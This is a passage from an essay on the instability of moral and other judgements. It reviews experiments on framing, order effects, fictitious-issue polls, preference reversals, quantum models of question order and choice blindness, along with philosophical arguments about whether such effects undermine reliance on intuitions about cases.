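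The moral status of the two actions can't depend on which one a questionnaire presents first. One could defend the respondents who saw Push first by saying that they learned something about Switch from it, perhaps by noticing that both actions kill one person to save five. But people who saw Switch first learned the same thing a minute later.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The same respondents then considered a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the best-known demonstration of a framing effect. A disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other respondents read about the same programmes in terms of how many people would die. (Some read about a nuclear meltdown instead of a disease, which made little difference.)

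Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the description mentioned deaths and 32% when it mentioned lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. The choice therefore depended on the wording for between 47% and 89% of philosophers and between 40% and 74% of the others.

The two descriptions may not be equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". On that reading, it makes sense to prefer the certain option in the first case and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that each respondent went on to a second scenario with the opposite wording, and there the choices were closer to fifty-fifty. If Mandel's reading fully explained the choices, the second scenario should have produced the same pattern as the first. This reply is good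 but not conclusive, because some people may have read the words Mandel's way and still stuck with their earlier choice to be consistent.

### Expertise and reflection

Many philosophers would expect training to protect them from these effects, and the experiment was a fair test of that expectation. Most of the philosophers (77%) already knew the trolley problem and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which philosophers often use to explain why Push is worse than Switch. Forty percent of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion on these matters before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also put half of all respondents in a reflection condition, where they read instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and then had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

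Participants given the instructions took longer, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case compared with 49 for everyone else. They were also less likely to rate the two trolley cases alike (39%, compared with 54% of those without the instructions). But the order of the cases and the wording of the disease problem affected their verdicts as much as everyone else's.

Familiarity, claimed expertise and a previously stable opinion did not reduce the effects either. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the trolley cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and this was one of many comparisons and included only 99 ethicists, so it does not show that ethicists are more suggestible.

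For the disease problem, the experiment could not have missed much of a benefit from philosophical expertise. The confidence interval implies that the effect of wording on philosophers, measured as an odds ratio, was between three-quarters and twice its size in the other academics. The trolley results are less clear. Philosophers showed a slightly smaller order effect on whether they rated the two cases alike (p = 0.08), and the interval is wide enough to include a substantial advantage. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say that their results surprised them and that they are still inclined to think a high enough level of expertise would help.

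Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested whether expert ethicists are less prone than laypeople to five well-known biases in a large online study. The ethicists showed some of the biases, but in some cases they did slightly better than laypeople. An advantage of that size could easily have gone undetected in the trolley data, so the finding is compatible with the earlier results. Experts in other fields have not done better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite an experiment in which intelligence analysts were more likely than college students to show the framing effect in the disease problem.

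### How large the effects are across experiments

The disease problem may exaggerate how much framing matters in general. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), which found the average effect of half a standard deviation mentioned earlier, compared different kinds of experiment. The original disease problem produced an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, and all other scenarios together produced 0.46. Many of those other scenarios were variants of the disease problem, with a different catastrophe or number of victims, and they had effects just as large as the original. Scenarios with no lives at stake produced 0.43, not reliably less than the 0.51 for life-and-death cases. Whether participants were students or took part online made no clear difference either.

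McDonald and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for chance, the effect varies between experiments with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the underlying effects are roughly normally distributed, most lie between zero and 1.1, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular case.

Publication bias is a further problem. Few small experiments with small effects had been published, and a suspicious number of results fell just past the threshold for statistical significance. The researchers added 93 hypothetical results to make the distribution symmetrical, which gave their corrected average of 0.22. This correction is rough, because small experiments can produce larger effects for other reasons, such as a more dramatic contrast between the two descriptions. Publication bias also cannot account for the effects in the disease problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had 1,378 usable first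 answers to their versions of it, and by the usual conversion their effects were about 1.1 for philosophers and 1.0 for the others.

Only 19 of the articles in the meta-analysis reported experiments in which the same people saw both descriptions. The average effect in those was 0.67, which may not be a larger shift than 0.50 because the two figures are calculated differently. When different people see each description, researchers divide the average shift by the spread of people's ratings. When the same people see both, they divide it by the spread of people's changes in rating, which is √(2(1 − r)) times as large, where r is the correlation between the two ratings. If r is 0.72, a shift of 0.50 on the first measure becomes 0.67 on the second. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found correlations close to 0.72 when people answered the same question twice, so both averages could describe the same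 shift.

The effects persist even when people see both descriptions and have a chance to notice that they are equivalent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong drew a similar conclusion from their 2021 experiment on four types of moral framing effect. They thought the results strengthened the evidence that *some* moral judgements are unreliable.

Experiments also differ in the question they ask about a case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked what the agent should do, while Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked how good or bad the action was. According to *It's not right but it's permitted*, researchers treat such terms as synonyms, but the evidence on whether people do is mixed. *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) tested this with 15 vignettes and four adjectives: "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" and "blameworthy". If verdicts differed between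 these words, that would not always be a framing effect in the strict sense, because one can consistently call an action wrong without blaming the person who did it, perhaps in a panic.

### Effects that did not hold up

Psychologists once reported that people's moral judgements shift with their surroundings, such as when they sit at a dirty desk. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, points out that this research has failed spectacularly to replicate, while framing effects have replicated well. He concludes that framing effects should no longer count as evidence that judgement is generally fickle. In his view, a person can have a stable intuition that the certain option is right when the description mentions lives saved, and an equally stable intuition that the gamble is right when it mentions deaths. The person can also see that the two intuitions cannot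 both be correct. Knobe compares this to a visual illusion that persists after we know it is one.

This would explain why familiarity with the disease problem did not protect philosophers. It also fits the shift towards fifty-fifty choices in the second scenario, if some people noticed the conflict and tried to be consistent. It does not explain why some people changed their answers to identical questions a week apart. People's answers seem to differ systematically between wordings and, on hard cases, to vary even when the wording stays the same.

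The evidence for order effects is less consistent than the evidence for framing effects, and the best-known failure concerns knowledge rather than morality. In a simple version of the philosopher Keith Lehrer's Truetemp case, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he is always right about the temperature around him, but he has no idea that this has happened. One day he believes, correctly, that it is 71 degrees in his room. Does he know that it is? Reliabilists, who hold that knowledge is true belief from a reliable process, seem committed to saying that he does, but Lehrer thought he clearly did not.

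In 2008, Swain and colleagues reported that the answer depended on what people had read just before. About 220 students rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that Charles knows. The average rating was 2.8 when the case came first, 2.4 after a clear example of knowledge, and 3.2 after a clear example of someone who was only guessing. Philosophers cited the result for years as evidence that intuitions about cases are unstable.

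Researchers who reran the experiment in 2023 with 1,626 people found almost no order effect. The averages were 3.61 when participants saw only the Truetemp case, 3.47 after the example of knowledge and 3.53 after the guess. Three earlier replication attempts by another researcher had also failed. The 2023 team then repeated two experiments by Jennifer Wright, who had found similar order effects with yes-or-no questions. In one, with 740 people, 57% said that Charles knows after they had read about the guess, against 39% of those who saw only his case. In the other, which used a text close to Lehrer's original and 555 people, the figures were 68% and 61%, too close to rule out chance. The team leaned towards treating the 18-point difference in the first as a false positive. That may be right, but the effect could also depend on the details of the text.

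Verdicts in these data differed more between response formats than between orders of presentation. Participants who saw only the Truetemp case and rated their agreement that Charles knows the temperature gave an average rating of 3.61, on the agreement side of the midpoint. When other participants read the same story and had to answer yes or no, only 39% said yes. The two groups took part in separate experiments, and people may be readier to agree with a statement than to assert it. Even so, someone with only the first result would probably have reported that most people think Charles knows, and someone with only the second would have reported that most people think he doesn't.

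## Does instability discredit verdicts about cases as evidence?

Two publications in 2008 turned results like these into an argument against relying on verdicts about cases. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong directed it at moral verdicts. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg, who ran the original Truetemp experiment, directed it at philosophers' use of cases in general. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

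1. People's verdicts about cases vary with factors, such as wording and order, that have no bearing on whether the verdicts are true.
2. Verdicts that vary in this way are unreliable.
3. We cannot tell which of our verdicts depend on such factors.
4. So we should not trust any verdict about a case without independent support.

As Demaree-Cotton explains, Sinnott-Armstrong is arguing against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be entitled to some moral beliefs without being able to infer them from anything else. If his argument works, Dannisha's belief that the bystander may throw the switch could still be true, but she is not entitled to it until she can infer it from other things she believes. That is hard, because arguments for moral principles often rest on verdicts about other cases.

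### Whether order is really irrelevant

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood doubt that most experiments on order establish the first step. Participants usually rate each case straight after reading it, so someone who rates Switch after Push may have learned something from Push. Horne and Livengood call differences that arise this way "updating effects", and reserve "genuine ordering effects" for differences that remain once all participants have read all the cases.

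The distinction is sound. Someone who reasons by the rules of probability may change their mind after each case, but their final confidence in a principle H after cases A and B is proportional to P(H) × P(A and B | H), which is the same in either order. (Sometimes the order is itself informative. A smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile. But when an experimenter picks the order at random, it carries no information about the cases.)

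Schwitzgebel replies that professional philosophers are unlikely to have learned much about trolley problems from a short questionnaire. He also has the kind of measurement that Horne and Livengood ask for. In a 2012 experiment, after participants had judged all the cases, he and Cushman asked them whether killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had seen side-effect cases like Switch first said yes, compared with 46% of those who had seen cases like Push first.

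This answers the objection for philosophers but not for everyone. In the figures Demaree-Cotton collects from the same experiment, academics in other subjects showed no reliable difference (51% and 55%), and non-academics moved seven points in the opposite direction. Philosophers may be more willing to adopt a principle that fits the verdicts they have just given.

Some changes of wording may also be relevant. In one experiment, 53% of laypeople said that "Jim" was obliged to shoot one captive to save the others, but only 19% said so when the agent was "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a mere framing effect, since people know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

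### How much variation makes a verdict unreliable

Horne and Livengood also point out that perceptual judgements show order effects, and hardly anyone concludes that we should stop trusting perception. So the second step cannot be right as it stands. Schwitzgebel agrees that what matters is how large and common the effects are.

Demaree-Cotton collected 30 effects of order and wording on moral verdicts. For each, she compared the percentages of people who gave a verdict under the two versions, and treated the difference as the share of verdicts that would change. On average, 20% would change and 80% would stay the same. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief is unjustified if its probability of error is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton thinks 20% is comfortably below that, and probably low enough for a belief that we remain willing to revise.

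Her calculation again assumes that nobody moves against the trend. Under the earlier formula, the largest possible share of changed verdicts averages 69% across her 30 effects, so her table is compatible with anything from 31% to 80% of verdicts surviving. In her most stable entry, 62% of people gave a verdict under one order and 66% under the other. This counts as 96% survival, but the true figure could be as low as 28%. The low figures are unlikely, because very many people would have to react to the same change in opposite ways. But some people probably do, which would put overall survival below 80%.

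Other features of the estimate bias it the other way, towards overstating the effect of framing. She left out a dozen comparisons that showed no significant effect, and most of the cases were difficult dilemmas, where people's views are probably weaker than on everyday moral questions. The meta-analysis of framing experiments described earlier offers a rough check. If ratings follow a normal curve and opinion is evenly divided, an average shift of half a standard deviation moves a net 20% of people across the midpoint. The shift corrected for publication bias, 0.22 standard deviations, moves about 9%.

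A verdict can also stay the same when the wording changes and still be wrong. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, notes that Demaree-Cotton equates stability with correctness in her conclusion. This overstates how many errors framing causes. A verdict that changes is still right under one of the two wordings, so if 20% of verdicts would change and both wordings are equally common, framing makes only 10% of verdicts wrong. Even if 69% would change, which is an implausible maximum, framing would account for an error rate of about 34%. For framing alone to produce Sinnott-Armstrong's 45% error rate, 90% of verdicts would have to change.

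He did not offer 45% as a precise cut-off, and others think much smaller effects matter. The philosopher Joshua May has argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgements, and those only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute May's estimates and argue that framing would be a problem even if those estimates were correct.

Instability could discredit verdicts if many irrelevant factors each contribute to it. Suppose that five such factors each have a 20% chance of changing a verdict, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them would change it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Demaree-Cotton raises this worry herself and notes that nobody had studied how such factors combine. They are probably not independent, since most of them should be able to change the verdict when a case is close, and none when it is clear.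 That would lower the overall figure but concentrate the changes in the hard cases that philosophers argue about.

### Fewer influences than expected

There may also be fewer such factors than the sceptics supposed. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe, 2021) reviews attempts to change moral judgements by making people feel disgust, for instance with foul smells or sounds of vomiting. Across 51 experiments with about 5,100 participants, the average effect was small, and it vanished after correction for publication bias. In the most striking experiment, 57 people drank something sweet, neutral or bitter, and the bitter drink seemed to make moral judgements much harsher. A replication with 1,137 people found no such effect.

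Order effects on trolley cases are real, but Knobe argues that they are narrow. They barely change verdicts on the footbridge case, and they do not affect every case that resembles Switch. In one dilemma, someone can push three people out of a train's path, but one other person will die as a result. Most people are fairly willing to accept this, as they are with Switch. But researchers found that reading the footbridge case first did not change verdicts on this dilemma.

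If Knobe is right, the first step holds for some verdicts and fails for many others. This is only limited help to the defender of verdicts, because a stable pattern of verdicts can still contain many errors. Knobe reanalysed a large cross-cultural survey that asked whether people could have free will in a deterministic universe, one where earlier events fix everything that happens. Overall, 47% said yes and 53% said no, with much the same split in every region. If the question has one right answer, about half of the respondents were wrong, even if order had no effect on their answers. This kind of disagreement seems to me a bigger problem for the method of cases than anything in the literature on order effects. Knobe accepts that such tensions exist and says he does not know what they imply for philosophy.

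### When the verdict holds but the conviction changes

Andow is willing to grant that most verdicts survive reframing, but he thinks moral philosophy still has a problem, because philosophers weigh verdicts against one another and a strong one can outweigh a weak one. He imagines John and Jane, who both think that it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal entitlement and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and Jane about the second, so they would probably design different welfare systems even though they agree on both verdicts. An irrelevant change of wording could therefore change their theories by changing only the strength of their convictions.

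The argument is good, but the evidence for it is rather thin. Andow relies on three experiments, one of which asked how much control the bystander had, which is not a moral verdict. In the experiment with the largest effects, the average rating of the standard trolley case was 4.08 or 2.68 on a six-point scale, depending on the order, so the two averages fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. Demaree-Cotton reports that in the same experiment, which had only 25 people in each group, the share who thought the agent shouldn't act was 32% in one order and 68% in the other. Many people's verdicts evidently changed, so the result cannot show that people's conviction changes while their verdicts stay the same.

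Andow proposes that philosophers ignore how strong a verdict feels and consider only which way it goes, though he suspects that they weigh strength too automatically to stop. Ignoring strength would also leave them unable to choose between conflicting verdicts. Andow suggests that surveys could help by showing how widely people share each verdict, but survey results also depend on wording.

### Telling the stable verdicts from the others

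The third step fails if people can pick out their own unstable verdicts. Jennifer Wright asked participants how confident they were in their answers and found that confidence predicted which cases would get stable answers. A philosopher could then keep the confident verdicts and set the rest aside.

Andow objects that the stability of confident people's verdicts does not show that framing does not affect those people. Suppose a change of order lowers everyone's rating by one point on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. A person at 4.5 drops to 3.5 and changes sides, while a person at 6.5 drops to 5.5 and does not. If confident people give more extreme ratings, confidence will predict stable verdicts even though everyone moved equally far. A philosopher who wants to know only which verdicts will hold can still use confidence as a guide, but the objection matters to those who also give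 stronger verdicts more weight.

The disease problem is more worrying. If Knobe is right that people have a stable intuition about each description, they could be confident in each answer and still contradict themselves. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, philosophers who said they had a stable opinion were no less affected by order and wording than the rest. The kidney experiments suggest that confidence may be a fair guide to whether someone will give the same answer when asked the same question again, but it may be a poor guide to whether they would give that answer to an equivalent question.

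Experiments can identify unstable verdicts where introspection fails, which is how we know to be careful with verdicts on Switch when it follows Push. Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that anyone who consults such experiments is seeking the support that he says verdicts need. Demaree-Cotton answers that removing a reason for doubt is different from supplying a reason for belief. If you learn that the lighting in a shop is normal, you lose a reason to doubt that a shirt is blue, but your reason for believing it is blue is still that you can see it. That seems right, though it only protects verdicts that researchers have tested or that closely resemble tested ones.

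### The expertise defence

Until the early 2010s, nearly all the experiments tested people without philosophical training. Defenders of the method of cases replied that philosophers are experts in their subject, as lawyers and mathematicians are in theirs, and that nobody judges mathematics by what untrained people find obvious. On this view, the sceptic has to show that philosophers' verdicts are unstable too.

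Schwitzgebel and Cushman did show this for some cases, and Horvath and Wiegmann then tested a wider range, giving five scenarios to ethicists and laypeople. In one, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that will draw it towards a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". For others, the sentence ended with the fisherman being killed. This change reliably affected laypeople but not ethicists. A version of the disease problem affected both groups, and a switch between "you" and another agent seems to have affected neither. Across all five scenarios, framing influenced both groups, and the size of the effect did not differ between them to a statistically significant degree.

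Horvath and Wiegmann think the ethicists had a real advantage in the shark case. They add that this does little to help the original defence, because nobody could have predicted without experiments where the advantage would appear. A result that is significant in one group and not in another is also weak evidence that the groups differ.

Regina Rini offers a better version of the defence. If someone asked Peter Singer whether we must help a drowning child, he would recall the answer he has defended for decades rather than work out a new one. The philosophers who show order effects are presumably those with no settled answer to remember, and their instability does no harm if they are not the ones who build theories on these verdicts. Rini argues that their claims to have stable opinions don't settle the matter, since a professional would be embarrassed to admit to unstable ones. Schwitzgebel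 himself would expect philosophers such as Frances Kamm, who has written a great deal about trolley cases, to be immune to order effects, but he has no data on them and there may be too few to test. The defence may therefore hold for certain people on certain questions. Even those people could be wrong, because a philosopher who has repeated an answer for thirty years may have settled on it because of how the question happened to be framed at first.

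### What each use of a verdict can tolerate

Klampfer (2018), in *Moral Thought-Experiments, Intuitions, and Heuristics*, compares an opinion poll about torturing suspected terrorists with a thought experiment about a ticking bomb. The question may be the same, but we treat poll answers as a record of what people think and answers to the thought experiment as evidence about whether torture is wrong. Klampfer doubts that this difference in treatment is justified. Even those who accept both uses should expect some faults to matter for one use but not the other.

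A pollster can tolerate a good deal of random inconsistency. If 14% of people would switch sides when asked again, in roughly equal numbers each way, the percentages hardly change. A 20-point effect of wording would ruin the poll, but a psychologist studying how people think about risk might treat the same effect as the main finding.

A verdict's value as evidence about morality depends on how likely it is to be right. If a verdict has the same probability r of being right whichever answer is correct, it multiplies the odds in favour of the answer it gives by r/(1 − r). That factor is 9 when r is 90%, 4 when it is 80% and only 1.2 when it is 55%. A moderately unstable verdict can therefore still provide some evidence. Instability is a bigger problem when an argument needs several verdicts to all be right. Five independent verdicts, each 90% likely to be right, are all right only 59% of the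 time, and at 80% the figure falls to 33%.

The amount of instability that matters also depends on how fine a distinction the argument needs. Anyone whose theory allows a surgeon to kill a healthy patient for organs has to explain away a verdict that researchers have found hard to shift. But if an argument relies on Switch being morally better than Push, even philosophers' judgements of that comparison vary with the order in which they see the cases. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiment, 54% of philosophers rated the two kinds of case alike when the one like Switch came first, and 73% when the one like Push came first.

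## Can asking about a case create the verdict it seems to report?

Asking Dannisha about the bystander again cannot show whether she had a view before she was first asked. To show that a question created a verdict, researchers need cases where an earlier view cannot easily explain the answer. They have asked people about things that do not exist, checked whether giving one answer changes the next, and tricked people into defending answers they never gave.

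### Opinions about laws that do not exist

In 1980 the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans about an imaginary Public Affairs Act, and about a third favoured or opposed it. When interviewers first offered the option of having no opinion, roughly one in ten still took a side. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (1986), Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick tried three more invented issues. They concluded that people answer largely because the wording of the question and the way interviewers handle "don't know" pressure them to.

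Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious Issues Revisited*, repeated the exercise in Britain. Interviewers in 210 constituencies asked people how far they supported or opposed one of two fictitious bills, a Monetary Control Bill or an Agricultural Trade Bill. The scale had a middle option but no explicit "don't know". Fifteen percent took a side on the first bill and 11% on the second. Another fifth to a quarter chose the middle option, perhaps to avoid admitting that they had never heard of the bill.

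These people seem to have guessed what the bill would do and then applied an attitude they already had. Labour supporters were more likely than others to back the Agricultural Trade Bill, possibly because they took it to be about aid and debt relief for poor countries, a prominent issue at the time. Their verdict on the bill must have been new, but they could have held the attitude behind it for years. This fits well with Fischhoff's idea that people build specific preferences out of basic values.

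Dannisha had never heard of the bystander either, but the trolley story gives her the facts, while people who are given only the name of a bill have to guess them, so different guesses can produce different verdicts. British respondents supported the monetary control bill by two to one and split evenly on the agricultural trade bill. An earlier American survey that used the same two names found the reverse.

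Pollsters worry that they also manufacture opinions about real policies. In *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, Best and McDermott tested this in experiments on the USA Patriot Act, a law few people knew much about. The evidence on real issues is harder to interpret, however. In 1964 Philip Converse examined the answers of Americans surveyed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On one question, their answers matched no better after two years than after four. Real changes of mind should accumulate over time, so Converse inferred that some people had firm opinions and the rest answered at random.

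The same pattern would appear if everyone had a fixed opinion and reported it with some noise. If people give their real answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, any two answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, however many years separate them. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) reanalysed the same surveys and rejected the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because someone can have an attitude and still vary in how they express it. Only the invented issues rule out an earlier opinion altogether, and most people declined to take a side on those.

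### Choosing and pricing

The bets described at the start, H (a likely win) and L (a long shot), come from an experiment that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose H and L about equally often, but 88% of them put a higher price on L. Even among those who had chosen H, 87% priced L higher.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough. Suppose someone moves nine tenths of the way from the prize to the bet's average value of nine chips. They would price L at 79 − 0.9 × 70 = 16 chips and H at 12 − 0.9 × 3 = 9.3. Choosing between the bets doesn't require naming a number of chips, so the chance of winning can count for more, which favors H because it has an 11 in 12 chance of winning.

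The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless experiments had produced the effect. In 1979 they ran their own experiments with real money, controlled for many other explanations, and still found the reversals.

A person whose preferences reverse may still have a definite preference. They might have a settled preference for H but be bad at pricing long shots. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found evidence for this when they added choices between each bet and a sum of cash. In nearly two thirds of reversals, people had priced L above a sum that they then chose over L. This is consistent with people having a settled preference but overpricing L. But this interpretation uses choices as the standard for judging prices, and someone who thinks that people construct both answers will see no reason to trust the choices more.

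### When one answer becomes material for the next

In 1988 Jack Feldman and John Lynch argued that a survey can create the correlations it measures, an effect they called self-generated validity. Someone who has just answered a question can use that answer to work out the next one. This is more likely if the earlier answer comes easily to mind and seems more relevant than anything else they can recall as easily. People who know a lot about a topic have other material to draw on, so an earlier answer should affect them less.

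The effect on a survey can be large. Suppose half the population would answer yes to each of two unrelated yes-or-no questions if asked it alone. If 30% of people reuse their first answer for the second question, the answers will match 65% of the time and have a correlation of 0.30, which a researcher could easily mistake for a link between two attitudes. Sturgis and Smith found a probable example. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on fictitious bills, and this link was stronger when the question about interest came first, though the difference was clear only for the Agricultural Trade Bill. After saying they were interested, people may have felt obliged to have a view.

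*Sometimes it does hurt to ask* (White, Pothos and Busemeyer, 2014) kept the order of the material fixed to isolate the effect of answering. Students saw two adverts in a row and rated how the second made them feel, from 1 (very unhappy) to 9 (very happy). On some trials they had also rated the first advert, and on others they had only looked at it.

| Experiment | Second advert | Average rating if first advert not rated | Average rating if first advert rated |
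|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (50 people) | Mixed, after a pleasant one | 4.34 | 4.04 |
| 1 | Mixed, after an unpleasant one | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| 2 (20 people) | Unpleasant, after a pleasant one | 4.36 | 3.81 |
| 2 | Pleasant, after an unpleasant one | 5.60 | 6.63 |
| 3 (41 people) | Unpleasant, after a pleasant one | 2.60 | 2.43 |
| 3 | Pleasant, after an unpleasant one | 5.52 | 6.29 |

In all six comparisons, rating the first advert pushed the rating of the second further from that of the first. The smallest shift, 0.17 of a point, falls just short of the usual threshold for significance on a two-sided test, but the other five are clearer. The adverts came in the same order whether or not the first was rated, so an order effect cannot explain the shifts.

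White and colleagues also considered whether people had used the first number as an anchor. On some trials in the third experiment, 21 of the participants saw a random rating presented as another person's. These ratings had almost no correlation with the ratings the participants then gave the second advert.

The experiments show that giving a rating can affect the next one, but the students may well have had a feeling about the first advert before anyone asked. Rating it could have drawn their attention to that feeling and sharpened the contrast with the second advert. They may also have felt the same about the second advert as they would have without rating the first, but chosen a more extreme number to show how much the two differed. Similar questions arise when people who grade texts work out their criteria as they go.

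### The quantum model of question order

White and colleagues had predicted the direction of these shifts from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics but not the physics. In ordinary probability, a 60% chance that someone will say yes can mean that the person already has an answer and we don't know it. In the quantum model, an undecided person has no definite answer yet, and answering puts them into a new state.

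The model represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length one, and each possible answer as a line (or, in larger versions, a plane or a higher-dimensional space). The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection, or shadow, on that line. Once the person has answered, the arrow lies along the line for that answer.

Suppose the line for "yes" to question A is 30 degrees from the line for "yes" to question B. The arrow starts 30 degrees from B's line and 60 degrees from A's. A person who is asked A first says yes to it with probability cos² 60° = 25%. A person who is asked B first says yes to it with probability cos² 30° = 75%. Whatever the first answer is, the second matches it with probability cos² 30° = 75%. The chance of a yes to A is therefore 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% when A follows B, compared with 25% when A comes first.

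Despite this large order effect, the two answers match 75% of the time in both orders. The same holds in larger versions of the model. Write p(Ay, By) for the probability of a yes to A followed by a yes to B, and use n for no. Then:

p(Ay, By) + p(An, Bn) = p(By, Ay) + p(Bn, An)

The proof is short. Let A and B now stand for the operations that project the arrow onto the "yes" answers. Projecting twice does the same as projecting once, so A² = A. The probability of two yeses, with A asked first, depends on the product ABA, and the probability of two noes depends on (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A). These add up to

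ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA

Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the probability of matching answers cannot depend on the order. The equation has no parameters that can be adjusted to fit the data, so the model's supporters regard it as a strong test.

In 1997 Gallup asked about 1,000 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Half heard the Clinton question first. The results below are for people who answered both questions, alongside those of a simple alternative model.

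| Honest | Clinton first, poll | Clinton first, copying model | Gore first, poll | Gore first, copying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.0% | 49.7% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| Clinton only | 4.5% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Gore only | 17.7% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 18.7% |
| Neither | 28.9% | 28.3% | 21.3% | 20.7% |

When the question about Clinton came first, 49.0% + 28.9% = 77.9% of people gave both men the same answer. When the question about Gore came first, 56.3% + 21.3% = 77.6% did. So the poll passes the test, even though 76% called Gore honest when his name came first and 67% did when it came second. Zheng Wang, Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues later checked 70 national surveys and found the equation held well in those too. Emori, Khrennikov and Iriki (2026) cite such results in *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* as evidence that judging changes the state of mind being judged.

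However, the copying model produces the same pattern from views people already held. It assumes that 48% thought both men honest, 5% only Clinton, 28% only Gore and 19% neither. Of those who thought differently of the two, a third gave the second man the same answer as the first, perhaps to seem consistent. I chose these percentages to fit the poll, but the equation holds for any others as long as the order of the questions does not affect who is inclined to copy, because the same people then give matching answers in both orders. Answers can therefore pass the test even if everyone already had a view of both men.

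The quantum model outperforms some specific rivals. Wang and Busemeyer (2016), in *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements*, asked 131 students to rate how effective public service announcements were for themselves and for their friends. The order of the two questions affected the ratings, and a quantum model fitted them better than a classical model with the same number of parameters. This is evidence against that classical model, but not against every account in which people already hold a view before they are asked.

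### People who repeat their own answers

Critics of the quantum model have pointed out that people usually stick to what they have just said. Someone who calls Clinton honest and then answers a question about Gore will almost certainly call Clinton honest again. But in the example with two lines, the basic model predicts that a person who says yes to A and then answers B will say yes to A again with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, so more than a third would reverse their answer. The model predicts these reversals because answering B disturbs the answer to A, which is also how it produces order effects.

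Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, reply that people may repeat an answer from memory without judging the matter again. They tested 325 people on 12 pairs of issues, asking question A, then B, then A again. To make remembering harder, they used a scale from 0 to 100 and gave people three-digit numbers to memorise along the way. Answers to A still changed, and the typical person's changes had a standard deviation of about 10 points. The changes were larger when A and B were less closely related, as the quantum model predicts. Across the 12 pairs, the squared correlation between answers to A and B was correlated with the squared correlation between the two answers to A (r = 0.86).

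Ordinary noise could produce both results. Few people can put a slider in exactly the same place twice, and careless answers to a question correlate less well both with answers to other questions and with repeat answers to the same one. The wording also encouraged people to change their answers, since they were asked what they thought "at this moment", now that they had considered the other issue. Because the larger version of the model predicts that at most about 10% of people will cross the midpoint, it no longer conflicts sharply with common sense, but it is also harder to distinguish from imprecise reporting.

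Emori and colleagues point to a more general theory, of "quantum instruments", which treats order effects separately from the way each answer changes the person's state. That may let a model include both order effects and people repeating their answers. However, White and colleagues recommended quantum theory partly because it allows only one mechanism by which judgements can be constructive, which makes it easier to prove wrong. The more general theory is more flexible, so it loses some of that advantage.

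### Defending an answer one never gave

Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, describe experiments in which participants saw two photographs of faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then used a card trick to secretly hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the swap, an effect the researchers call choice blindness. Some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had, such as its earrings.

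Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the first page, a slip of paper glued over part of it came off, revealing new statements. Two of the statements now said the opposite of what people had rated, but the ratings stayed the same. The experimenter had each person read the statements aloud, summed up the apparent opinion ("so you do agree that...?") and asked for an explanation.

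Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the question. They accepted the rest, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9, nearly a third of reversals went unnoticed. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged which position each participant had argued for. By their unanimous verdict, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. The strength of the arguments also correlated strongly with the false ratings (r = 0.71, compared with 0.59 for unaltered ratings).

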